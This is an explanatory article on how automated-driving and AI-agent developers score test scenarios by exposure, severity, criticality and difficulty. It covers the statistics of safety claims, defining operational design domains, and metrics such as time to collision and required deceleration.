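# Scoring how difficult test scenarios are, and what such scores can prove about safety

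## What a safety claim from scenario tests says

Scenario-based testing means judging an automated system's safety by putting it through chosen situations instead of waiting for them to arise in use. Developers of self-driving cars run such tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Developers of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, test them on sets of tasks. Both groups use the results to claim, roughly, that a system is safe enough to deploy because it passed a certain number of tests of a certain difficulty.

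A list of passed tests can show that a system will be safe in service only if we also know how often each kind of situation occurs, how likely the system is to fail in it, and how much harm a failure would cause. ISO 21448, an international road-vehicle standard (ISO, 2022), uses the same factors. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it considers a vehicle safe when no "unreasonable" risk remains, meaning none that society would judge unacceptable. Deciding which risks are unacceptable is a value judgement, which developers turn into a number called an acceptance criterion.

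### The basic terms

A *scenario* is a description of a sequence of events that a system must handle. For example, a van pulls into the lane 20 metres ahead of an automated car on a dry motorway in daylight, travelling 10 metres per second slower. Engineers describe such a case at three levels of detail. Myers and Saigol (2020) adopt these levels from the German research project PEGASUS in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. "A van cuts in" is a functional scenario. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres, and a concrete scenario fixes every value.

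Scores such as exposure and severity are usually called *scenario metrics*. *Exposure* is how often a kind of scenario occurs in operation, per hour, per kilometre or per task. It is measured for cut-ins as a class, not for this exact van, because any one exact combination of gap and speed has zero probability. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review from the European SUNRISE project, therefore describes exposure with both a frequency for the class and a probability density for the values within it. *Severity* is how much harm follows if the system fails. Carmakers commonly grade it from S0, cosmetic damage, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injury.

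*Criticality* is how close a scenario comes to an accident. Here, the gap to the van closes in two seconds if neither vehicle changes speed, and a car that reacted instantly would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. *Complexity* is how much there is to perceive, predict or decide. It is low here because there is only one other vehicle and one sensible response. *Difficulty* is how likely a given system is to fail, so it depends on both the system and the scenario. The same scenario is easy for a car that registers the van at once, but a car that takes a second and a half has 5 metres left and must brake at 10 m/s², about the limit of tyres on dry asphalt.

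These scores often differ for the same scenario. A crowded junction at walking pace is complex but hardly critical. A pale trailer lying across an empty road 200 metres ahead is neither complex nor critical, yet a camera system that never learned to recognise the shape may drive straight into it. The SUNRISE review states explicitly that criticality scores do not by themselves establish the overall safety of a driving system. They are used to find the scenarios worth testing.

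Suppose an AI agent is asked to free disk space on a company server by deleting old log files. The scenario is the request together with the server, its contents and the agent's permissions. Exposure is the share of the agent's jobs that look like this one. Complexity is low because the job involves a few folders and one command, and a human administrator would finish it in ten minutes. Severity could still be high if the folders also hold the only copy of the customer records. Since there are no distances or speeds from which to compute criticality, the nearest equivalent is how few steps separate the agent from something irreversible, in this case a single command. Difficulty is how often this agent, with these tools, deletes something it should have kept. Ranking a test set by human working time would place this job among the easy ones.

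### Adding up the risk

The terms meet in one sum, taken over all classes of scenario:

risk = Σ (exposure × probability of failure × severity)

Suppose a car's driving falls into two classes and we count every failure as equally severe. The sum is then a failure rate per kilometre.

| | Ordinary driving | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Share of kilometres | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Failures per kilometre within the class | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 10⁵ |
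| Contribution per kilometre driven | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Share of all failures | about 9% | about 91% |

The car fails about 1.1 times per 100 million kilometres, and about 90% of those failures occur in a rare class of driving that makes up one kilometre in a thousand. Halving the failure rate in that class would lower the total by 45%, compared with less than 5% for halving it in ordinary driving. A million test kilometres in the natural mix would have about a 99% chance of producing no failures, so the engineers would learn very little. A million kilometres entirely in the rare class would produce about ten failures.

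This is the argument for testing hard scenarios, and it depends heavily on the exposure figure. If the rare class actually makes up 0.2% of driving, the true failure rate is almost double, and no amount of testing inside the class would reveal the error. Severity can also change how much each class contributes to risk. If failures in ordinary driving happen at higher speed and do ten times the harm, the two classes contribute equally.

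Real classes are also less tidy than those in the table. An annex to ISO 21448 multiplies such factors in a worked example for a single kind of hazardous behaviour. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that several behaviours can lead to the same injury. In their example, an automated car is behind a lorry with plates of ice on its roof. The car may follow too closely because it cannot see the ice, or it may see the ice fall and swerve badly. Both routes can end with ice hitting the car, so both belong in the sum. Where routes overlap, adding their probabilities counts some accidents twice, so the sum is an upper bound on the probability of harm.

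Their other, more fundamental objection is that the annex treats exposure as known from field data and independent of the car. But a system that works only in traffic jams, or whose route planner prefers motorways, will spend more time behind lorries. Changing the system can therefore change the weights in the sum as well as the failure rates, so applying exposure figures from human drivers to an automated fleet needs some justification.

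Myers and Saigol separate prescriptive rules from risk-based ones, and a single pass contributes differently under each. Under a prescriptive rule, such as never colliding when all other road users behave reasonably, one violation fails the system. Under a risk-based rule, a test yields only a severity level, because even a good driver cannot avoid every crash that somebody else causes. Severity levels are meaningful only across many tests, once the assessor has weighted each concrete scenario by its probability within its class.

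### Why developers cannot simply drive

The obvious alternative is to skip the classes, drive the car in normal traffic and count accidents. The mathematics is short. Suppose the car fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the trials did all pass, the largest *p* still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one for which a clean record would have had a 5% chance:

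(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* = −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Three hundred tests without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. To confirm the one-in-10⁵ rate of the rare class above, the car would need to drive 300,000 kilometres inside that class without a failure. It would need three billion kilometres to confirm the one-in-10⁹ rate for ordinary driving.

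*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied this bound to the death rate for human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

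That distance applies to the most favorable case, in which no one dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of finishing without one. Even a fleet twice as safe would have less than a one-in-four chance. If deaths do occur, the developer has to estimate their rate, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that doing so to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing with 95% confidence and 80% statistical power that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same 100 cars. The distances are impractical only for rare outcomes, though. The failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, and the same fleet could cover either in two months or less.

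Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods before launch, including scenario testing, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then. Their calculation became a standard reason for scenario-based testing. One fleet, Waymo's, has since driven comparable distances, but it did so while already in service, so this doesn't help a developer decide whether to launch.

The bound also assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Lorenzo Strigini put it in a mailing-list exchange about the RAND figure, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A software update or a move to a new city breaks that assumption, and the developer then needs an argument for counting the miles driven before the change.

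Engineers at BMW and their co-authors (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) call the reliance on mileage the "Approval Trap". *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* describes how BMW sought approval for a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The engineers examine the car's components instead of treating the car as a sealed box. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian when at least two of its three sensors detect one. Over 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Adjusted for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, and the chance that two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole car as a sealed box would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same figure.

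The hundredfold saving depends on camera, lidar and radar failing independently. Heavy spray that blinds two of them at once would undo much of it. Savings of this sort usually depend on such assumptions. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals for reducing road testing. They found that all were incomplete or had other serious flaws, and that none could fully replace road testing. They also distinguish the risk in one scenario, which scenario tests measure, from the average risk a system brings to society, which a decision to deploy depends on. The risk sum connects the two if its list of classes is complete.

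### Scenarios nobody has listed

It never quite is, and ISO 21448 has a scheme for saying so. The standard covers harm that arises although nothing in the car is broken. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that takes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a clear motorway. The name for the absence of unreasonable risk from such causes is "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The scheme sorts scenarios by two questions, whether the developer knows of them and whether they cause the system to behave hazardously:

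| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2: evaluate the risk and modify the system until it is acceptable |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3: show by testing and statistics that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Whether a scenario is hazardous and whether it is known both change over time. A scenario is hazardous only for a system that mishandles it, so the set of hazardous scenarios changes with each new version of the software, just as difficulty does. A scenario becomes known when somebody thinks of it or a test car encounters it.

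The usual diagram of the scheme, which shows area 3 shrinking as work proceeds, is easy to misread. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. A developer can make a thousand harmless unknown scenarios known without reducing the risk. According to the survey *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard also provides no way to measure how large the hazardous set is or how often its scenarios occur; it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk and leaves the choice to the developer.

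The risk sum omits unknown hazardous scenarios. Suppose the car in the table also meets an unlisted situation on one kilometre in a million, and fails on one in ten of those kilometres. That adds 10⁻⁷ failures per kilometre, about nine times the total from the two known classes. Passing every test in both known classes would not change this added risk.

### The order of the work

A developer first defines the operational design domain, the conditions of road, weather, speed and place in which the system is meant to operate, and estimates how often each class of scenario occurs there. The developer then scores how dangerous or complex each driving scenario is or, for an agent, how hard each task is. These scores have to be checked against the system's own failures, since a scenario that looks hard to an engineer may be easy for the system. If the scores match those failures, the developer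 can test mostly hard cases, as long as the results are weighted by how often each case occurs in real use. Next, the developer works out what share of the domain the tests covered and estimates the risk from everything they missed. The developer has a figure to compare with the acceptance criterion only after completing these steps.

The sequence continues after launch. ISO 21448 requires developers to set up field monitoring before release, and a hazard that first appears in service can lead them to reopen the risk evaluation.

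## Defining where the system will operate and how often each situation occurs

A safety claim applies only within the *operational design domain*, or ODD, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. If a developer designs a car for dry motorways, the car's test results support no conclusion about snow, and every exposure figure in the risk sum has to describe driving on dry motorways. Before choosing any tests, the developer therefore writes the domain down in enough detail that somebody else could tell whether it includes a given street on a given evening.

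### Writing the domain down

Most developers start from a standard list of attributes, which makes it harder to forget one. BSI's *PAS 1883*, a British specification from 2020, contributed to the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which is mainly for vehicles that drive themselves within set limits. BSI then turned PAS 1883 into a guide to ISO 34503. *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (BSI, 2025) drops the content that ISO 34503 superseded and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as cyclists.

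The lists are trees with three main branches: scenery (roads, junctions, structures), environmental conditions (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). Each branch divides until it reaches something measurable, so "weather" leads to "rain" and then to millimetres per hour.

Simulators and onboard software need the same content in a fixed format. ASAM, an industry association that sets standards for simulation and testing, released one, OpenODD, in April 2025, and version 1.0.0 is still current. OpenODD specifies a data model with rules that include or exclude conditions (ASAM, 2025). Users can write a domain as a spreadsheet, in the plain-text format YAML or in ASAM's own scenario language, and convert between them. Volkswagen is implementing OpenODD at its self-driving affiliate MOIA America, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

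A general-purpose AI agent has no fixed domain of this kind, but a robotaxi's can be quite short. Here is one for an imaginary service in part of a single city:

| Attribute | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 60 km² around the city centre | The harbour tunnel |
| Roads | Speed limit of 60 km/h or less | Motorways, level crossings |
| Vehicle speed | Up to 50 km/h | Anything faster |
| Rain | Up to 5 mm per hour | Heavier rain, snow, hail |
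| Visibility | At least 200 m | Denser fog |
| Rain after dark | Up to 35 km/h | Anything faster |

Unlike the other rows, the last row links several conditions. Without it, the table would permit 50 km/h on a wet night because it permits 50 km/h, rain and darkness separately. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of a domain, and the links between them its ontology. They note that engineers can often state the ranges easily, but that some of the links are almost impossible to define in advance, especially where they depend on the weather.

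A finished table still leaves out what the car has to do. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) gives an illustrative list of 21 behaviours for motorways, cities and freight hubs, including responding to a cut-in and turning left across traffic. It describes conditions using the PEGASUS project's six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environment, and digital information. Combining the behaviours with the conditions produces families of scenarios. For the robotaxi, a left turn across traffic in dry or wet weather, by day or by night, makes four families. Developers can then calculate coverage as a percentage of the listed families.

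### A cut-in at three levels of detail

A family of scenarios is too vague to run in a simulator, so engineers define it at three increasingly specific levels: functional, logical and concrete. The motorway cut-in is an example.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without input from the driver. At the functional level, it describes a cut-in as another vehicle suddenly merging in front of the automated one. Engineers, lawyers and police officers can all discuss the case using this description, but it is not yet precise enough for calculations.

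To build the logical scenario, engineers can take parameters from the regulation's own list, which includes the two vehicles' initial speeds, the distance between them lengthwise and sideways, and the sideways speed of the vehicle cutting in. They can add the condition of the road surface, its curvature or the light. The table sets ranges for five parameters and then one value for each:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
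|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 15 to 36 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the van, as a share of the car's | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Gap when the van enters the lane | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Sideways speed of the van | 0.3 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Dry |

The van from the first section, 20 metres ahead and 10 m/s slower, is one concrete scenario. Ten values for each of the four numerical parameters, on two surfaces, would give 20,000 concrete scenarios, and each further parameter with ten values would multiply that number by ten. These scenarios are not all equally likely. The logical scenario gives a range for the gap but doesn't specify whether 6 metres is as common as 40, so a failure at 6 metres could add a lot to the risk sum or almost nothing.

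### Counting encounters

Researchers usually measure how often a situation occurs by recording ordinary driving and counting. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) uses recordings from one car with three radars and a camera. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times, which produced 63 hours of data. Software labelled what every nearby vehicle was doing and then searched for combinations of labels. A vehicle counted as cutting in if it became the vehicle directly ahead while changing lanes. The search found 297 cut-ins (4.71 per hour) and 1,300 cases of a vehicle ahead slowing down (20.6 per hour).

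The accuracy of these rates depends on how many events were counted. If cut-ins occur independently, a count of 297 has a standard error of about 17, and the true rate probably lies between 4.2 and 5.3 per hour. A scenario type seen three times in the same 63 hours could have a true rate anywhere from 0.01 to 0.14 per hour, and one never seen could still occur as often as once every 21 hours. Rare scenario types can make up most of the risk sum, so the exposure rates that matter most are often the least certain. The SUNRISE review, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, notes that research on scenario exposure has seldom discussed this uncertainty, although statisticians in other fields have studied it extensively.

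To learn how often close cut-ins occur, the developer also needs the probability density within the class. One approach is to assume a standard curve, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution, and fit it to the observations. This needs little data, but the estimates can be badly wrong if the data don't follow the curve's shape. For example, if gaps average 40 metres with a standard deviation of 25, a normal curve assigns about 5% of cut-ins a negative gap, which is impossible because the van and the car would overlap.

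*Kernel density estimation* avoids choosing an overall shape. It places a small bump, the kernel *K*, on each of the *N* observations and averages them:

f(x) = (1 / N*h*ᵈ) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / *h*)

Here *d* is the number of parameters and *h*, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bumps. If *h* is too small, the estimate has a spike at every recorded cut-in, and if it is too large, real features are blurred away. De Gelder and Op den Camp chose *h* by leaving out one observation at a time and checking how well the others predicted it. The exposure of a region of parameter values is the class rate multiplied by the density's share in that region. If 2% of cut-ins leave a gap of less than 5 metres, a car meets such a cut-in about every 10.6 hours (4.71 × 0.02 = 0.094 per hour).

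Carmakers also use a much coarser scale from ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics. The SUNRISE review describes E4 as a situation that is almost certain to occur during a single drive. E3, E2 and E1 mean medium, low and very low probability, each an order of magnitude apart, and E0 means "incredible". The scale suits early discussions, when nobody has recordings. It is too coarse for the risk sum because, on an hour's drive, cut-ins and slowing vehicles would both be E4, although one is more than four times as common as the other.

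### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Exposure also has a legal use. United Nations Regulation 157 has applied since 2021, at first to speeds up to 60 km/h and, since a 2023 amendment, to speeds up to 130 km/h. It requires that the active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation offers two computer models of a competent and careful driver for judging whether a collision is preventable. It sets no numerical threshold for "reasonably foreseeable", so engineers have tried to compute one.

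According to the SUNRISE review, Nakamura and colleagues fitted a curve to each parameter of recorded cut-ins and treated the range holding 99% of the distribution as foreseeable. A fixed percentage doesn't account for how common the scenario type is. At 4.71 cut-ins per hour, the remaining 1% amounts to one every 21 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would meet about 47 cut-ins outside the foreseeable range daily.

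de Gelder and Op den Camp set the limit as a rate instead. They choose a threshold ε, in encounters per hour, and look for a parameter range such that

class rate × probability of falling outside the range = ε

Cut-ins occur 4.71 times per hour. If the threshold for cut-ins outside the range is one per ten hours, the range must cover 97.9% of the distribution, since 4.71 × 0.021 is about 0.1. Many ranges meet this requirement, so the engineer still has to decide which parameters to restrict.

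The answer depends mainly on the tail of the distribution, where kernel estimates are weakest. Beyond the most extreme observation, the estimate is only the edge of somebody's chosen bump. The pair therefore tried a second method, *extreme value theory*, which uses only the observations past a high cut-off, in their case the most extreme 10%. Under a mild assumption, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough cut-off approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. The chance of exceeding the cut-off by more than *z* is then

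(1 + γz/β)^(−1/γ)

with γ and β fitted to the data. For a slowing vehicle ahead, the cut-off was 1.18 m/s², which one case in ten exceeded, or 2.06 per hour. With γ = 0.051 and β = 0.36, the rate falls to 0.1 per hour at a deceleration of about 2.34 m/s². Any harder braking would count as unforeseeable at that threshold.

The two methods give different limits for how slow a vehicle cutting in may be, as a share of the automated car's speed:

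| Threshold | Kernel estimate | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|
| One per 10 hours | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| One per 100 hours | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The two methods are not exactly comparable, because the kernel range also restricts the gap, while the second method considers only the speed ratio. But both classify the van in the worked example, which has a speed ratio of 0.67, as unforeseeable at the first threshold and foreseeable at the second. A driver who reacts after 0.75 seconds could avoid a collision with the van by braking at just under 5 m/s², and one of the regulation's driver models allows 6 m/s². A developer who adopted the first, looser threshold could therefore excuse a collision that a careful driver would have prevented.

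De Gelder and Op den Camp offer both thresholds only as illustrations and say that large fleets may need a much lower one. They estimate that the recordings must last roughly 1/ε hours. For the 1,000-car fleet to meet only one cut-in a year outside the range, ε must be one in 365,000 hours, so they would need roughly 365,000 hours of recordings, and they had 63. Frequency need not be the only criterion for what is foreseeable. De Gelder and Op den Camp also describe work at Waymo in which engineers combine basic scenarios into new ones and treat these as foreseeable even if no recording contains them.

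The phrase is now used beyond the motorway systems it was written for. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the same UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles in June 2026. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the supplier AUTOCRYPT, describes a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable and preventable accidents within the system's defined ODD. On that reading, the duty covers fewer situations if the developer defines a narrower ODD.

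### How the estimates go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of two events is an easy mistake to make when the events are related. Suppose one cut-in in ten leaves a gap of less than 8 metres, and one in ten involves a vehicle at least 20% slower than the car. If the two are independent, 1% of cut-ins are both close and slow, and the car meets one every 21 hours. But drivers who pull out of a slow queue may squeeze into small gaps. If half of the close cut-ins are also slow, the share is 5% and the car meets one about every four hours. Engineers often assume independence because kernel methods need far more data as the number of parameters grows. Nakamura and colleagues assumed it for their 99% range. De Gelder and Op den Camp could not justify it for their own recordings, but they acknowledge that Nakamura's method would probably be more accurate where the assumption holds.

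Other errors enter before anyone calculates a probability, when engineers decide which details to record. The cut-in model of de Gelder and Op den Camp has three parameters and assumes that the other vehicle holds a constant speed, so it cannot represent a van that cuts in and immediately brakes. According to the SUNRISE review, a scenario description needs the colour of the vehicle ahead, for example, only if the system's response depends on colour. That rule is hard to apply, because a developer who doesn't know that the camera misses pale trailers has no reason to record that a trailer was pale. Software can check a scenario file's format, but a correctly formatted file may still omit important details or show two cars driving through each other.

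Recordings also reflect where and when they were made. The 63 hours came from one route, in daytime and good weather, and de Gelder and Op den Camp say that using them for a substantially different domain needs extra arguments. A developer moving from one city to another could check the common classes with little driving. If cut-ins were twice as frequent in the new city, ten hours of driving would produce about 94 instead of 47, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For a class that occurs once in 1,000 hours, detecting the same doubling would take thousands of hours. The developer could therefore confirm that the common classes occur at similar rates in both cities and still have badly wrong rates for the rare ones.

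Finally, conditions can change during a trip. The United Nations regulation lists events that a motorway system cannot know of in advance, including road works, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The system must then ask the driver to take over, and if nobody responds, it must perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk. A robotaxi has no driver to ask. If rain passes the 5 mm limit during one trip in 300 and the service runs 3,000 trips a day, an average of ten trips a day will leave the domain with passengers on board. Those trips will cluster, because one storm can catch most of the fleet within minutes, and many cars will then need somewhere to stop at once. The tests therefore have to cover the arrival of heavy rain, even though the table of conditions excludes it.

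### Deriving the domain from recordings

All of this assumes that experts can write an adequate list in the first place. In January 2026 Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, proposed building the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude, speed and distance, becomes the centre of a kernel, and the kernels combine into a score between 0 and 1:

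α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The method classifies a new state as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. It sets this threshold using held-out records, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar states. If engineers also supply states known to lie outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearest kernels until those states score low enough.

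The kernel method is attractive because its shape follows links between parameters that nobody wrote down. A simpler method draws the smallest convex shape around all the records, which can also enclose combinations that never occur. The researchers compared the two on data from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, after cutting a region out of its vertical component. The convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7% of test states from the missing region. The kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had the region's points as counterexamples.

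They also tested it against the full known domain, with 622,110 records for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the states the method accepted were in the domain. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of states like those recorded, it recognised only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one. It rejected far more than 10% because the test states were spread across the whole domain, and the recordings included no states from large parts of it.

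Christensen and colleagues state that the result shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The domain includes any dangerous conditions in the recordings and omits harmless ones that nobody recorded. The method also merges repeated records before drawing the boundary, so a state that occurs daily affects the domain no more than one that occurred once. A developer using it would still have to estimate exposure separately.

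## Scoring how dangerous or complex a driving scenario is

The cut-in from the last section has 20,000 concrete versions, even on a coarse grid. A developer with time for a few hundred track tests needs a way to rank them. Ranking them by exposure, criticality or complexity gives three different orders.

Researchers define criticality in different ways. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in their review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, define it as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) uses the word for a combination of how challenging a manoeuvre is and how often it occurs. A developer who put the second kind of score into the risk sum would count exposure twice.

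### Time to collision and required braking

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits Hayward with introducing the most common metric, *time to collision*, in 1972. It is the time until two vehicles touch if neither changes speed or direction. For one vehicle following another, it is

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂)

where d is the gap, v₁ the speed of the vehicle behind and v₂ the speed of the one ahead. If the vehicle behind is no faster, the time to collision is infinite. Two cars 10 metres apart, both at 30 m/s, therefore look perfectly safe, although the second driver would have almost no time to respond if the first one braked. *Time headway* covers that situation. It is the time the vehicle behind needs to reach the other's present position:

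THW = d / v₁

The headway between these two cars is a third of a second. Regulators in several countries use headway to recommend following distances and to set fines.

Neither time gives the braking the car needs. A car that loses a speed difference of Δv at a constant deceleration a closes the gap by Δv²/2a while it does so. Setting this equal to the gap gives the *required deceleration*:

a_req = Δv² / 2d

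The *brake threat number* divides the required deceleration by the hardest braking available. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

In both examples, an automated car is driving at 30 m/s. In the first, another car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 22 m/s. In the second, a stationary object lies 75 metres ahead. The table assumes maximum braking of 10 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one.

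| | Car cutting in | Stationary object |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 20 m | 75 m |
| Closing speed | 8 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Time to collision | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Time headway | 0.67 s | 2.5 s |
| Required deceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Brake threat number, dry | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Brake threat number, wet | 0.32 | 1.2 |

The two cases have the same time to collision, but the cut-in is more critical by headway and the object is more critical by required deceleration. Required deceleration equals Δv / (2 × TTC), so at the same time to collision, the braking a car needs grows in proportion to its closing speed. The cut-in requires gentle braking, while on a wet road the car cannot stop before reaching the object.

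A delay makes the difference larger. If the car takes one second to respond to the cut-in, it is 12 metres behind the other car and must brake at 2.7 m/s². After the same delay, it is 45 metres from the object and must brake at 10 m/s², the limit on a dry road. Engineers also express this as *time to brake*, the longest the car can wait and still avoid a collision by braking as hard as possible. On the dry road, that is 2.1 seconds for the cut-in and 1.0 second for the object.

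A score based on steering gives another result, rating the two cases as equally easy provided that the next lane is free. To pass an obstacle, a car has to move sideways by half the combined width of car and obstacle before reaching it. If both are 2 metres wide, the distance is 2 metres and the required sideways acceleration is 2 × 2 / 2.5², or 0.64 m/s², in both cases.

All these figures also depend on a prediction of what the other vehicle will do. The standard formula for time to collision assumes the other vehicle keeps its speed. If the car that cuts in starts braking at 4 m/s², the time to collision falls from 2.5 to 1.7 seconds. A developer who wants to allow for sudden braking therefore has to choose another motion model or also look at headway.

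### Crossing paths

Time to collision works best when one vehicle follows another. At a junction, a simple version can miss a crash. Suppose two cars approach the same crossing point at right angles, both at 10 m/s, with their centres 26 and 30 metres away. They reach the point 0.4 seconds apart. A model that treats each car as a single point predicts no contact, so it gives an infinite time to collision, but two cars of ordinary size (4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide) would hit each other.

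Giving the cars their real shapes fixes this example, but the metric still jumps. Westhofen and colleagues describe how a slight change in another vehicle's heading can remove the predicted collision, which moves the score from a low number to infinity even though the real danger has hardly changed.

*Post-encroachment time* avoids predicting a collision. It is the gap between one road user leaving a shared area and the next one entering it:

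PET = t_entry(second) − t_exit(first)

If a cyclist leaves the crossing area at 4.0 seconds and a car enters it at 5.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Analysts can read it directly from a recording, but only after both have passed. It also doesn't show how the gap came about, so a driver who braked hard to let the cyclist clear the road can record the same 1.2 seconds as one who coasted through. A predictive version estimates both arrival times in advance and gives 0.4 seconds for the two cars above.

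### Adding harm and probability

The metrics so far give no indication of how bad a crash would be. Energy-based metrics do, because the energy that a crash releases rises with the square of the closing speed. A related measure, *delta-v*, is the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. When two vehicles collide in line and stay together, the change for the first one is

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × (v₂ − v₁)

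where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. Westhofen and colleagues cite a model by Joksch that puts the probability of a death in a two-vehicle crash at about (delta-v / 31.74)⁴, with delta-v in metres per second. Suppose that the stationary object is a parked car of equal mass, and that the automated car doesn't brake in either case. Delta-v is then 4 m/s for the cut-in and 15 m/s for the parked car. The estimated probability of a death is about 1 in 4,000 for the first and 1 in 20 for the second, a ratio of almost 200 for the same time to collision.

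The *conflict index* joins severity to closeness. It multiplies the energy of a hypothetical crash by a factor that shrinks as the post-encroachment time grows:

CI = α × ΔK / e^(β × PET)

ΔK is the change in kinetic energy, α is the share of it that reaches the occupants, and β is a constant that depends on things like the country, the road layout and visibility. With β at 1 per second, a miss by three seconds scores about one-seventh as high as a miss by one second at the same energy. β sets how many seconds of clearance offset a faster impact, so the score depends on how β is calibrated as well as on the measurements.

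Probabilistic metrics replace a fixed limit with a distribution. The *crash potential index* is the probability that the required braking exceeds what the car can deliver, averaged over the length of a scenario. Suppose available braking varies with the tyres and the road surface, and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 7.5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s². At the moment described in the table, there is a 16% chance that the car can't brake hard enough for the stationary object. For the cut-in, the chance is about 1 in 24,000.

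Other methods simulate many possible futures. A *Monte Carlo* estimate samples many possible steering, braking and accelerating actions for every road user, gives more weight to the plausible ones and calculates how often the car collides. This works for junctions and crowds that the simple formulas can't handle, but its accuracy is limited by the model of how people drive.

### From a number to a verdict

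Time to collision and required deceleration apply to one instant, but a scenario lasts many seconds, so engineers usually take the worst value. They can also measure how long the score stays beyond a threshold, which may rank scenarios differently. Suppose one car's time to collision drops to 1.0 second but stays below 2 seconds for only half a second, while another's stays near 1.5 seconds for five seconds. The first scenario has the worse minimum, although the second spends ten times as long below 2 seconds. Westhofen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say which way of combining values over time is best, and that comparative experiments are needed.

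Thresholds vary just as much. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) tests cut-offs from 1 to 4 seconds for time to collision and from 2 to 5 m/s² for required deceleration. Both worked cases are critical at a time cut-off of 3 seconds but not at 2 seconds. Only the object case is critical under the deceleration cut-offs, and it is critical at all of them. *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of driving scenarios generated with a language model, labels times to collision under 0.5 seconds unsafe and those from 0.5 to 1 second near misses, so both cases would count as safe.

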